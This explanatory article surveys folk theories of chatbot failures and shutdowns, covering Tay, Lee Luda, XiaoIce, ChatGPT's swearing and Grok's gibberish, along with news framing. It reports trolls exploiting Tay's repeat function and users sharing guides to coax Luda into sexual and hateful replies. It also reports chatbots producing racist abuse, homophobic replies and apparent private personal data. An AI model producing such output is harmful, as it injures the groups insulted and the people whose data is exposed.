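# How the public explains chatbot failures and shutdowns

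## Folk theories, and the ways a chatbot fails or is shut down

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, which learn how to continue a piece of writing from very large collections of text. Chatbots sometimes insult people, make things up or change their manner from one day to the next, and the companies that run them sometimes restrict or withdraw them. The company may explain what happened late, briefly or not at all. Users also explain it to one another, drawing on what they know of computers, companies and people. Researchers who study how people use technology call these users' explanations folk theories.

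### What a folk theory is

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works, which people use to interpret it and decide what to do. Researchers borrowed the idea from anthropology and cognitive science but have not agreed on one definition. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) compares four. All four concern informal knowledge, but they differ on whether that knowledge has to be causal. One describes causal theories that people build to explain the world and intervene in it. Another covers any understanding that did not come directly from formal teaching in science.

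The causal sense is more useful for chatbots because it separates a folk theory from an opinion. "ChatGPT has got worse" is an opinion, but adding "because OpenAI is saving money on it" makes it a folk theory. It now includes a cause that the user cannot see, it could be false, and it suggests something to do, such as paying for a better plan.

A technical account also names causes, but engineers can check it against the system's design and records. People keep a folk theory because it is useful to them. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 users of Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, aged 19 to 25, for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, also from 2018. They count a folk theory as good enough if it helps its holder reach a goal, whether or not it is correct. Folk theories are often fragmentary, and one person can hold several that are inconsistent with each other.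 A mental model, the nearest related term, is closer to a blueprint of how a system's parts work.

Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "folk" describes the style of an explanation, not the education of the person giving it. Researchers and officials have folk theories too. The phrase "stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a critique of language models' scale, the origins of their data and the harms of their output. It became a folk theory when people started using it as a complete description of the models.

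Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups for *Into the black box* and found that ordinary users form folk theories of chatbots by interpreting terms they have heard, such as "machine learning", trying the chatbot out, and comparing it with familiar objects. The term "machine learning" could mislead them because it suggests that a chatbot keeps learning from whoever talks to it, which most current chatbots do not do.

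### From observation to action: an example from Reddit

Reddit, the discussion site, offers an unusually clear example of a folk theory because researchers could compare users' guesses with the facts. Reddit's administrators sometimes "shadowban" an account, which means its owner can keep posting but isn't told that nobody else sees the posts. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) describes how users come to suspect a shadowban. A user sees that a post has drawn fewer replies than expected and infers that the account has been shadowbanned, perhaps as punishment for a rude comment. The user then posts in a forum where an automated program replies with the account's true status.

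Over a decade, 52,539 people ran this check 94,173 times, and in 96.6% of cases the account had no shadowban. The researchers also surveyed 500 users about their reasons, and 16% mentioned low engagement, 10.6% a removed post, and 5.5% something controversial or antagonistic they had written. Some described technical faults that a shadowban could not have caused.

The 96.6% figure is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because the researchers counted every post in the forum as a suspicion, while conceding that people can post there for any reason. Someone who thinks a shadowban is unlikely may still find a quick check worthwhile. Reddit also hides individual posts without notice, so a user could be wrong that their account was shadowbanned but right that somebody had hidden a post. The figure does show that a real but secret practice can produce many false alarms. Suchow and colleagues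 add that a platform's owner could change users' suspicions just by admitting or denying that the practice exists.

Chatbot users reason the same way. They notice an odd reply, guess at a hidden cause, and decide what to do. They seldom have a forum where they can find out whether they guessed right.

### What can make a chatbot's output go wrong

In August 2026 users noticed that ChatGPT had begun to swear. Graham Barlow described one such chat, about the series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately*. Barlow had written "God damn", but ChatGPT was the first to use a stronger word. Вильтовский's *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, on the Russian site Lifehacker, collected explanations from Reddit. One user supposed that ChatGPT swears because it trains on Reddit. Others said it was copying their own style. Another said they never swore,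 so it could not be copying them, and guessed that it was trying to sound more human.

These guesses involve different parts of the system, most of which are real. The first is the training data. According to Lin, a model learns from its training text which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The company then trains it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Both stages adjust the same weights, the numbers inside the model that hold what it has learned. Text from Reddit could therefore explain why ChatGPT is able to swear, but it doesn't explain well why the swearing started in August, unless something else changed then. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) noted that the complaints coincided with a new model for free users, though OpenAI had not confirmed a connection.

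A chatbot can also learn from its users after release, if its maker builds it to. People usually cite Tay as an example, which Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day.

The company's instructions are another possible cause. The company can place a "system prompt", which the user normally does not see, ahead of the user's message to tell the model how to behave. OpenAI also publishes a general description of the behaviour it wants, the Model Spec, and revised it in the week of the swearing. According to Вильтовский, ChatGPT should avoid profanity by default under the Model Spec, but the context or the user's style can override this. For example, a request to talk like a pirate implicitly asks for a pirate's vocabulary. The user's own prompts are therefore also a cause, and "God damn" may have been enough to prompt the swearing. It remained unclear whether OpenAI meant to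 loosen the rule in practice or produced the swearing as a side effect of some other adjustment.

A filter is a separate check that blocks or replaces a chatbot's input or output. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose official app uses filters to interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But DeepSeek had also trained the model itself to avoid these subjects, so removing the filters would not make its answers neutral. Outsiders could discover this because DeepSeek published the model's weights. With ChatGPT or Grok, they usually cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter.

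Some failures have more ordinary causes. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software picks one, often partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Software also breaks. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes a user who asked Grok for a PDF and received paragraphs of unconnected words, beginning "match it without and your they". xAI called this a "rare temporary generation glitch" and advised people to start a fresh chat or regenerate the reply. Some users reported that the gibberish continued after they refreshed the page. "Glitch" hardly explains the failure either, but nothing in the reports pointed to trolls or to a design.

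### Why a chatbot seems to learn from its users

A current model's weights stay fixed during ordinary use. When ChatGPT behaves differently for everyone, OpenAI has probably trained the model further, replaced it, rewritten the system prompt, adjusted a filter, or started routing some messages to a different model from the one the user selected.

A chatbot can seem to its user to have learned something even though its weights have not changed. Suppose someone tells a chatbot on Monday to call her Captain. It does so for the rest of the conversation because the app sends the earlier messages back to the model with each new one. Lin calls this contextual memory, and it lasts only as long as the earlier text fits into what the model can read at once. If the chatbot still calls her Captain in a new conversation on Friday, the app has probably used external memory, which means it saved a note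 outside the model and inserted it into the prompt. Neither kind of memory changes the third kind, the information in the weights, so the chatbot does not call other users Captain.

Companies may also keep conversations and use them to train later models, so users' words can affect everyone's chatbot, but only if the company decides to use them. Hostile users can greatly change a chatbot's behavior within their own conversation, and they can affect other people's conversations if the chatbot retrieves web pages they have written. They ordinarily cannot teach a current chatbot bad habits just by talking to it.

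### What people call a shutdown

People use "shutdown" for several events, which differ in how much of the chatbot remains. In the simplest case, a company takes a bot offline, as Microsoft did with Tay, and nobody can talk to it. A company may instead limit the length of conversations. In February 2023, Microsoft restricted its Bing chatbot to five exchanges at a time after long chats had produced strange replies. The bot was still available, but users could no longer get the behaviour that some of them had come for. A company can also remove a single feature, as the makers of the companion chatbot Replika did with erotic role-play. Users may then feel that someone has gone, even if the bot keeps its name, face and stored memories.

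In a retirement, a company withdraws one model but keeps the service running. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users protested, though they could still use ChatGPT with other models. A closure ends a whole service or feature, so users can no longer reach its characters there. A government can also order a withdrawal. In 2023, after Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI blocked it in Italy for about four weeks, while people elsewhere continued to use it.

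None of these events requires a company to delete the model's weights, so it could often restore what it took away. Users who campaign for a return are therefore making a technically reasonable request. If the service has shut down, the obstacle may be a lack of money or of people to run it.

### The main explanations

Five explanations recur when users discuss a chatbot's failure or shutdown. Users call a restriction or update a "lobotomy" when they think it has damaged the chatbot's mind or personality.

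| Explanation | What happened, on this view | Who is to blame | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted innocence | The chatbot began harmless and learned its bad behaviour from people | The people it learned from, or the public at large | Better company, or protection from bad company |
| Troll | Hostile users deliberately caused the misbehaviour | Those users | Banning them, or making the bot harder to manipulate |
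| Missing filter | The maker failed to install checks that would have stopped the output | The maker, for carelessness | Filters, and more testing before release |
| Owner intent | The behaviour reflects what the company or its owner wanted | The company or owner, for a choice | Public pressure, outside rules, or leaving the service |
| Lobotomy or killing | A restriction, update or withdrawal damaged or ended the chatbot | The company, for intervening | Reversing the change or bringing back the old version |

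A person can hold more than one of these explanations. For example, someone can consistently think that trolls provoked a chatbot and that its maker should have anticipated them. The corrupted-innocence and troll explanations are often based on the same events, but corrupted innocence requires a bot that learns while in use, whereas the troll explanation requires only a prompt that works once. The missing-filter and lobotomy explanations are opposed, because the filter that some users demand may be what others experience as the damage.

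People can also blame something that is not in the table. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative patterns in chatbots' replies, found that users' explanations shape whether they blame the model, its designers or themselves. Some people do not look for anyone or anything to blame. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro in which users with a background in computer science, or long practice with chatbots, treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny.

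### Person-like language and belief in a mind

Corrupted innocence, lobotomy and killing are all things that happen to living beings. Using these words for a chatbot is anthropomorphism, which means describing or treating a machine as if it had human traits. Mind attribution is the narrower belief that a machine can think, intend or feel. Researchers measure it with questions or infer it from what people say. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes two dimensions along which people attribute minds. Agency covers capacities such as planning and self-control, and experience covers pain, pleasure and other feelings. Someone who thinks that Grok chose its words to please its owner credits it with agency, while someone who thinks that a restriction hurt it credits it with experience. A person may well accept one of these ideas and reject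 the other.

The tendency is much older than ChatGPT. Joseph Weizenbaum built an early chatbot, ELIZA, in the 1960s and saw users credit it with understanding it did not have. Later research, reviewed in *LLMorphism* (2026), found that people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines.

Someone who calls a chatbot conscious may not believe that it is. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that could explain the claim "this chatbot is conscious", some of which involve no belief. A company may talk this way to sell a product. Replika's makers, for example, advertise an "empathetic friend" but state on a help page that it is not sentient. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of a fan forum may want to show loyalty to the forum. Users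 may also imagine that the chatbot is conscious, as they would with a cartoon character, or adopt the claim as a working assumption without judging it true. The other attitudes include half-belief, full belief and delusion. The same range plausibly applies to "they lobotomised it", which can be a joke, a way to show membership of a group, or a sincere report of an injury.

*Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) similarly argues that people can explain what a robot does by its "beliefs" without having a view on whether it has any. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) found that individual users switch between treating a chatbot as a tool and as something like a person, depending on the risk they are trying to manage.

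For Peters, whether people believe a claim depends on whether they treat it as true when they reason and make decisions, and on how firmly they hold it against contrary evidence. Behaviour is some evidence of belief but not conclusive, since a user can sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one.

Describing chatbots in human terms can mislead people even when they do not believe chatbots have minds. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews with regular chatbot users in the United States and India, found that people said chatbots "think" and "know" partly because they lacked other words. Some were clearly using these words as shorthand. But interviewees often assumed that a chatbot had "read" and "understood" the sources it linked to, so most took for granted that its answer matched them, and few clicked the links to check.

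## What social media users said about Tay and Lee Luda

Researchers have studied what social media users posted about Microsoft's Tay, which tweeted racist abuse in March 2016, and Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that gave hateful replies in January 2021. In both cases, some people thought users had taught the bot to behave badly. Tay did learn from the people who talked to it, but Luda apparently did not, so comparing the two cases is a good way to test that explanation.

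### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how it worked. Tay searched a store of recorded conversations for exchanges similar to the current one and ranked the possible answers. Its makers also used material from improvisational comedians. They wanted Tay to be unpredictable and have opinions because they assumed that people want more from a chatbot than efficiency. Tay told jokes, read horoscopes and commented on selfies. It also learned from the people who wrote to it, and according to its Twitter profile, it would get smarter the more they talked.

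Users soon began asking Tay about race and politics. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of private conversations with it and explained how to use a function that made it repeat what they typed. One user got Tay to repeat a white supremacist slogan. Others sent it pictures, and it replied with comments about Hitler. Tay also insulted Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom online mobs had already harassed, and tweeted that the Moon landings were a hoax. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. It came back a week later, but Microsoft quickly removed it again. By then it had posted more than 93,000 tweets.

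### A thousand tweets about Tay

Neff and Nagy studied how Twitter users responded to Tay. They looked at tweets with the hashtags #taytweets, #tayandyou or #tay from 23 March to 6 April, and selected those that commented on Tay's tweets, features or abilities. This gave them 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, that referred to Tay's actions and personality. They read these for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, wrote down their own impressions, and then compared notes to find blind spots. They call the method phenomenological, meaning that it describes how something appears to the people who experience it.

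Users' reactions to Tay fell into two broad themes. In the first, users saw Tay as a naive and vulnerable victim that people had ruined. One user quoted the proverb that it takes a village to raise a child, and said that if the village is Twitter, the child becomes "a vulgar, racist, junkie troll". Another asked why Microsoft should apologise when Tay had only "held up a mirror", and added that "prejudice is learned". Some blamed millennials, although Microsoft had built Tay to talk like one. Others compared Tay to Donald Trump, who was then running for president.

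In the second theme, users saw Tay as a threat and a sign that technology was getting out of control. "Microsoft created the new Ultron!" wrote one user, referring to the robot villain in the Marvel films. Others brought up the *Terminator* films. A few suspected that Tay was part of a conspiracy to learn people's weaknesses and manipulate them.

Neff and Nagy present the "victim" and "threat" themes as contradictory views of people, as either powerful and immoral or helpless before their machines, but the sample tweets overlap more than this suggests. The writer of one "threat" tweet predicts that AI will "follow human vulnerabilities" until we get an AI Trump. This writer sees the same cause as the writers of the "victim" tweets, human influence, but responds with fear instead of pity. The victim theme also mixes different views. The tweet about the village clearly explains Tay's behavior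 as corrupted innocence, but a person who calls Tay a mirror need not think that it was ever innocent, that it has a mind, or that kinder company would have done it any good.

Neff and Nagy did not count how many tweets belonged to each theme, so we can't tell from their study which was more popular. They also don't say how many tweets used the hashtags, or how they chose among those that qualified. People who tweet about a chatbot are not a representative sample of the public. Neff and Nagy report no "careless company" theme, but they could easily have missed one, because they selected tweets about Tay's actions and personality, which probably left out many that were just about Microsoft. Most of the two-week period came after Microsoft published *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), in which it apologised and blamed a coordinated attack, so some of the tweeters may have been repeating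 what they had read.

### Symbiotic agency

Neff and Nagy are not satisfied with either theme, since each puts the cause almost entirely on one side. They build on the work of the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used "proxy agency" for cases in which people get others to act for them, such as by hiring a lawyer. Neff and Nagy extend this idea to tools and call it "symbiotic agency", in which people act through a technology that also affects what they can do and how they see things. They use "agency" to mean what people and tools do when they interact, so the term doesn't imply that Tay could plan or intend anything.

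The repeat function is probably the clearest illustration. A malicious user supplied a slogan, and Tay posted it under its own name. The tweet required both the user's words and the function and audience that Microsoft provided. Expectations also mattered. Microsoft intended Tay to be a fun tool for young people, but many Twitter users took it for an objective record of what society thinks, which it was never built to be. Neff and Nagy call such beliefs about what a technology is for "imagined affordances" and argue that they shaped how people used Tay.

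This describes how the tweets came about better than either theme does, but it does not settle who was to blame, because two parties can both be necessary for an outcome that only one of them could have prevented. The biological metaphor is also a bit strong, since symbionts depend on each other for survival and Twitter did not depend on Tay.

### Trolls, bad company or bad design

Part of the troll explanation is well supported, because the people on 4chan and 8chan discussed what they were doing. The explanation accounts for why someone asked Tay for racist remarks but not why Tay made them, and it may not cover all of the tweets. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) reports that Tay at first only repeated what trolls told it but soon began saying offensive things unprompted.

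If Scherer is right about the sequence, Tay did pick up bad habits from people, as the corrupted-innocence explanation requires. It is unclear how much of the abuse came about this way, because the repeat function needed no learning and a screenshot of an offensive tweet may not show what led up to it. Neff and Nagy state that they are not trying to explain how Tay became antisocial.

The "innocence" half of the explanation is harder to defend. Tay's profile described it as having "zero chill", and journalists who tried it in the first few hours found it funny but also rude and quick to take sides. Microsoft had designed Tay to have opinions and let strangers shape them. Scherer noticed that much of the commentary still gave the impression of a "cute, innocent little chatbot" that Twitter had led astray. He also saw practical problems with blaming the people who taught it, because it is hard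 to trace one remark among nearly 100,000 tweets to its source, and people can teach a bot something bad without meaning to or without knowing that it is learning from them.

Other critics blamed Tay's design, and Ftrain's *Meet Tay* collected several of them. Ben Brown, who had a bot startup, asked why Tay learned from an unfiltered stream of tweets, why no human checked what it posted, and why it lacked a topic filter that would at least have kept it from discussing Hitler. This is the missing-filter explanation, but Brown could only see from the outside that nothing had stopped the tweets, so he couldn't tell whether a filter was missing or had failed.

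Caroline Sinders objected more broadly that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw". She wrote that releasing a bot that talks to people only on Twitter, with its long history of harassment, was an oversight by Microsoft. Quinn made much the same point after Tay's insult, and said that designers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Both criticized the decision to let a bot learn in public where people were known to be cruel, a problem that blocking the word "Hitler" would not have solved.

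The design looks worse the more predictable the trolls were. This is probably the strongest reading of the known facts, but it is a judgment about responsibility that the tweets can't prove.

The tweet about the mirror excused Microsoft, but Anthony Garvan, whose own bot had turned racist, used a similar idea to accuse the company. He complained that machine-learning engineers forget that their data comes from a "deeply flawed world". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* accepts that Tay was a mirror of sorts, but calls the image "profoundly mediated" because Tay's output depended on how Microsoft had designed it to process other people's words and respond.

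### The better-behaved bot in China

Microsoft built Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it already had in China. XiaoIce had tens of millions of users by 2016 and no comparable scandal. Neff and Nagy emphasize this contrast, arguing that the same code became "a racist sociopath" among American internet users but remained sociable in China. If that comparison holds, it is the best argument for blaming the users who talked to Tay.

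But the online environments of Tay and XiaoIce differed in more than the character of their users. Fortune (2016) pointed out that XiaoIce had learned its language from a heavily censored web, where local watchdogs would probably have shut down anyone who tried what the trolls did to Tay. If so, XiaoIce is evidence for filters as much as for well-behaved users, although the filter was on the web around the bot and not in the bot itself. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who also noted how different the two environments were, but guessed that researchers were still trying to work out why only Tay had turned nasty.

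Neff and Nagy also mention that the Chinese networks were less public than Twitter, which gives trolls a smaller audience and makes an offensive reply less likely to become news. XiaoIce may therefore have behaved somewhat worse than its reputation suggests.

In August 2017, Microsoft's bot got into trouble on QQ, the messaging service of the Chinese company Tencent, where it was available under its Chinese name, XiaoBing. It told users that its "China dream" was to go to America. Another bot on QQ, BabyQ, answered "No" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. BusinessLIVE's *Chatterbox China chatbots go rogue* (2017) reported that BabyQ was gone from QQ while XiaoBing was still answering, but Tencent ended up removing both. A spokeswoman told The National that the chatbots came from other companies and were offline "to undergo adjustments", and didn't mention the replies. Liu's *‘My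 China Dream is moving to the United States’* called the removal censorship.

The 2017 incident weakens the argument from XiaoIce because it shows that "well behaved" depended on the standard. XiaoIce could produce replies that were unacceptable where it operated, and it was removed when this happened. Its good record until then partly reflected what people there were allowed to say and see. Wanting to go to America is hardly comparable to praising Hitler, and an incident in 2017 can't show that XiaoIce was abusive in 2016. Comparing XiaoIce with Tay still makes it likely that the setting mattered a great deal to what happened to Tay, but it can't separate the effect of the users from that of the moderation, the privacy of the chats, or differences between the two bots.

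### Whether a chatbot can be evil

All of these explanations assume that Tay's tweets were in some sense its own. Zemčík (2020), in *Failure of chatbot Tay was evil, ugliness and uselessness in its nature*, considers this a mistake. Many users, commentators and even experts treated Tay so much like a person that Zemčík classes the tendency as a cognitive bias, a systematic error in judgment. Zemčík argues that Tay could not think and so meant nothing by its statements, that people mistook a compilation of other people's words (parroting) for Tay's own views, and that they treated it as a member of the human social world, to which chatbots do not belong.

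The first two points are convincing for Tay, and almost literally true of its repeat function. They also undermine more than Zemčík's title suggests, because if Tay couldn't be evil since it meant nothing by what it said, then it couldn't be innocent either, and nobody corrupted it.

The argument's weaker step is inferring what people believed from what they wrote. A way of talking can be widespread without being a bias, and someone who tweets about Ultron may just be joking. Peters's distinction between believing that a chatbot is conscious and merely saying so applies here too, because nobody can tell how many of the tweeters thought Tay held opinions without asking them. The argument also does little to excuse Microsoft. Quinn was insulted whether or not Tay meant it, and if the bot can't be responsible, we still have to ask who among the people around it is.

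### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a South Korean startup, opened Lee Luda to the public on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The company had trained it on about 10 billion messages between couples on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. The messages came from Scatter Lab's dating-advice services, including Science of Love, where people submitted their chats to find out whether the other person liked them. Luda chatted naturally, could copy a user's way of talking, and gained around 800,000 users in three weeks.

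*Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot ‘Iruda’ Case and Its Implications* (Choi and Hong, 2021) dates the start of the trouble to 30 December, when someone on the forum Arca.live posted about Luda as a sexual object. Users then posted guides to making Luda a "sex slave", with screenshots, and others shared discriminatory replies from the chatbot. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) reported that Luda responded to the word "lesbian" with "I really hate them".

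The next complaint concerned privacy, because Luda had given users what appeared to be real people's names, addresses and bank details. Oh (2025) explains in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* that Scatter Lab had at best the consent of the person who submitted a conversation, and never that of the other person in it. The company announced Luda's suspension on 11 January 2021, and on 15 January it said it would destroy Luda's database and dialogue model. The privacy regulator fined it 103.3 million won (about $90,000), according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. In June 2025, a Seoul court awarded class action plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each. The company has appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

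Many people saw Luda as a repeat of Tay. Daum's *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* described users sharing ways to "educate" Luda, and said that it learned from their conversations with it. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied this, saying that Luda did not immediately learn from its chats and that the company would introduce such material gradually, with signals about what was acceptable. Oh also concludes that Luda, unlike Tay, drew only on messages sent before its release.

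The corrupted-innocence explanation, taken literally, is wrong about Luda. People probably believed it because Luda remembered details from earlier in a conversation, which could make a guide to "training" it appear to work.

The hateful replies most likely came from the old messages. Oh is more cautious, because Scatter Lab has not let outsiders see what the messages contained, and it isn't obvious that couples' private chats would be full of hatred for gay people. Luda did have a filter, which rejected certain keywords, so the missing-filter explanation needs adjusting too. Kim admitted that no such list could prevent every inappropriate conversation, and had also expected users to abuse the bot. Scatter Lab therefore foresaw the danger but relied on a filter it knew was imperfect.

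Kim also described Luda as an "immature child" that had not yet learned what is disrespectful, so the company kept the image of a child even though it rejected the idea that users had corrupted its bot. Oh objects that this image shifts responsibility from the developers to everyone who talked to Luda. *Questioning Anthropomorphism as an AI Techno-myth* (2023) similarly argues that seeing Luda as a student, a sexual object or a child hides the network of developers, regulators and users that shaped it. The paper holds that everyone in the debate contributed to this, not only the company.

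### What Korean users posted

The guides and the worst screenshots that became famous were not typical of what Luda's early fans shared. For *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), Cho, Kim and colleagues collected 639 posts with chat screenshots from a Luda board on DC Inside, a site similar to Reddit. The posts date from 1 to 8 January 2021, before a wave of trolls reached the board. Three researchers labelled each conversation by its content and by what the user seemed to be testing, with moderate agreement.

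| What the posts contained | Share of 639 posts |
|---|---|
| Talk as between friends or romantic partners | 41.8% |
| Hate speech, controversial issues, sexual perversion or harassment | 23.5% |
| No sign that the user was testing Luda | 49.1% |
| A test of Luda's technical abilities | 17.8% |
| A test with hate speech or sexual harassment | 8.5% |

The first two rows describe the conversation and the other three describe its purpose, so the rows overlap. The table also leaves out some smaller categories.

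In some of the conversations about hateful or controversial subjects, Luda brought up the subject first. Cho and colleagues did not count how often this happened, but it is their most useful finding for assessing the troll explanation. The users had not been trying to provoke Luda, and they posted on the board about their astonishment. Trolls cannot have caused those replies, at least not during those conversations.

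The same team reanalyzed the posts in *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (2022), comparing how users behaved in the chat with the titles they gave their screenshots. In 16% of posts the user was "double-faced", which usually meant being friendly to Luda and then mocking it on the board. Another 10% expressed surprise, with titles such as "Is this really AI...?" People who were negative both in the chat and on the board tended to blame a malfunction or system error, while those who were positive in both wrote of having found a true friend. The researchers couldn't determine the user's attitude in more than half of the posts.

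In the double-faced posts, users seemed fond of Luda in their chats but not in their titles, so this kind of evidence can mislead anyone who reads only one or the other. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample covers one week on one fan board and that users chose which screenshots to show. The sample probably understates the hostility because it ends before the trolls arrived. Scatter Lab said that about 85% of Luda's users were teenagers, but nobody knows the ages of the people who posted.

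Users of Arca.live disagreed about whether a chatbot could be wronged at all. Oh reports that some insisted Luda was a lifeless algorithm and that human laws about harassment did not apply. Others replied that a chatbot with some degree of intelligence deserved the same dignity and rights as a person. News coverage then moved to other topics. Choi and Hong used software to sort 849 news stories by topic and found that about 42% of those from the five days up to the suspension dealt with sexual harassment or discriminatory replies. Over the next three days, 55% were about the destruction of the model and its data.

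Some users missed Luda. On its last day, one wrote, "I'll wait for you", and in June 2021, when the bot had been offline for five months, a birthday post on its Facebook page drew about 10,000 comments. Scatter Lab chose these examples for an ethics document it published in 2022, and it released a new version of Luda late that year, so the examples are poor evidence of how most users felt.

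## How companies and news outlets explained chatbot failures

Many people hear about a chatbot's failure from the news without ever having used the chatbot. Journalists usually can't inspect the system, so they rely on screenshots, experts and what the company tells them. Their stories may pass on the company's explanation or change it.

### Whom the news blamed for Tay

*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) examines how journalists framed the event in 56 stories about Tay from thirteen news sites. A frame is the angle from which a story presents an event, including whom it makes responsible. About half of the sites were Spanish, and the rest were English-language sites such as The Guardian and The Verge.

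Three coders sorted the stories among five frames taken from an earlier study of political news: conflict, human interest, economic consequences, morality and responsibility. They also recorded each story's account of the cause, who was responsible and who was harmed. The coders agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement. Responsibility was the main frame in about half of the stories.

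| What the coders recorded | Share of 56 stories |
|---|---|
| Responsible: Twitter users | 40% |
| Responsible: Microsoft | 17% |
| Cause: an orchestrated attack | about a third |
| Cause: the interaction between people and Tay's software | 18% |
| Cause: a failure of the machine-learning code | 14% |
| Harmed: Tay, as a human being or "baby robot" | 33% |
| Harmed: the groups Tay insulted | 12% |
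| Harmed: Twitter users or people in general | 9% |
| Harmed: AI | 9% |
| Harmed: Microsoft | 5% |

Journalists blamed users more than twice as often as they blamed Microsoft, but the numbers are small, about 22 stories against 10. At least 43% of the stories held neither responsible. The paper later states that most of the news explained the failure as an orchestrated attack, but its figures show only that this was the most common explanation.

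Journalists also gave the corrupted-innocence explanation. Their stories presented Tay as the victim almost three times as often as they presented the people it had insulted as victims. A quarter of the stories also described Tay as having become a mirror of the worst of humanity, much as some Twitter users did.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the coverage was simplistic and favoured Microsoft's interests. This conclusion depends partly on their view of who was to blame. They argue that everyone who interacted with Tay shared responsibility for what it did, but that only Microsoft is accountable for it and must explain what happened, justify it and prevent it from happening again. On this view, users are answerable for their own messages but not for Tay's. The position is reasonable, but counting news stories can't establish it. Someone who thinks the trolls were mainly to blame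 could read the same table as evidence of fairly accurate reporting. The figure for the insulted groups is harder to defend, because those groups were harmed whoever was to blame.

The sample also has limits. The researchers chose general newspapers by their readership in Spain, kept only those with at least two stories entirely about Tay, and added international and technology titles they considered important in Spain. They say the sample covers April to November 2016, but Microsoft launched Tay, apologised for it and withdrew it for the second time in March. If the stated period is right, the study missed the busiest week of coverage.

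### The path of "coordinated attack"

Microsoft's wording changed within a day. On Thursday 24 March, a spokesperson emailed reporters about "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote in the company's apology that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

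The second version sounds like a report of a computer break-in, with the company as a victim. But the trolls exploited, among other things, Tay's repeat function, which was a feature rather than a hidden flaw. The Verge's Nick Statt noticed that Lee didn't explain the vulnerability in detail, but his article, *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot*, still opened by summarising Lee's account of a subset of users who exploited a flaw.

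Softpedia reported that Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" for Tay's behaviour, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quoted the same phrase after remarking that "she learned a little too much, too fast". TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown* went further than Microsoft in blaming people. It asked how the failure happened and answered, "It's basically all our fault", and later added, "Way to go, 'subset' of humans."

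Lee did not blame only users. A few sentences after describing the "attack", he wrote that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". *"Not Understanding" was Tay's Vulnerability?* (Durusau, 2016) reproduces the passage. TechRadar's story included both the attack and Microsoft's acceptance of responsibility for the oversight, but the attack was the more compelling explanation because it had culprits and a motive.

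Some journalists were suspicious of this. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* cites Madhumita Murgia of The Telegraph, who suggested that Microsoft's strategy would be to start a debate about how hateful Twitter users were. The 56 stories partly support this, since 21% repeated remarks about AI that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made at the company's annual conference. But some journalists may have got the idea of an attack from the discussions on 4chan, which they could find without Microsoft's help.

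### The Facebook bots that "invented a language"

In the summer of 2017, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had begun to talk in their own language. The company's researchers had published an accurate explanation before the story became famous, but it made little difference.

The bots came from a negotiation experiment described in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). Two negotiators had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each of them, and neither knew the other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 such negotiations between people and trained a model to imitate them. The model wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

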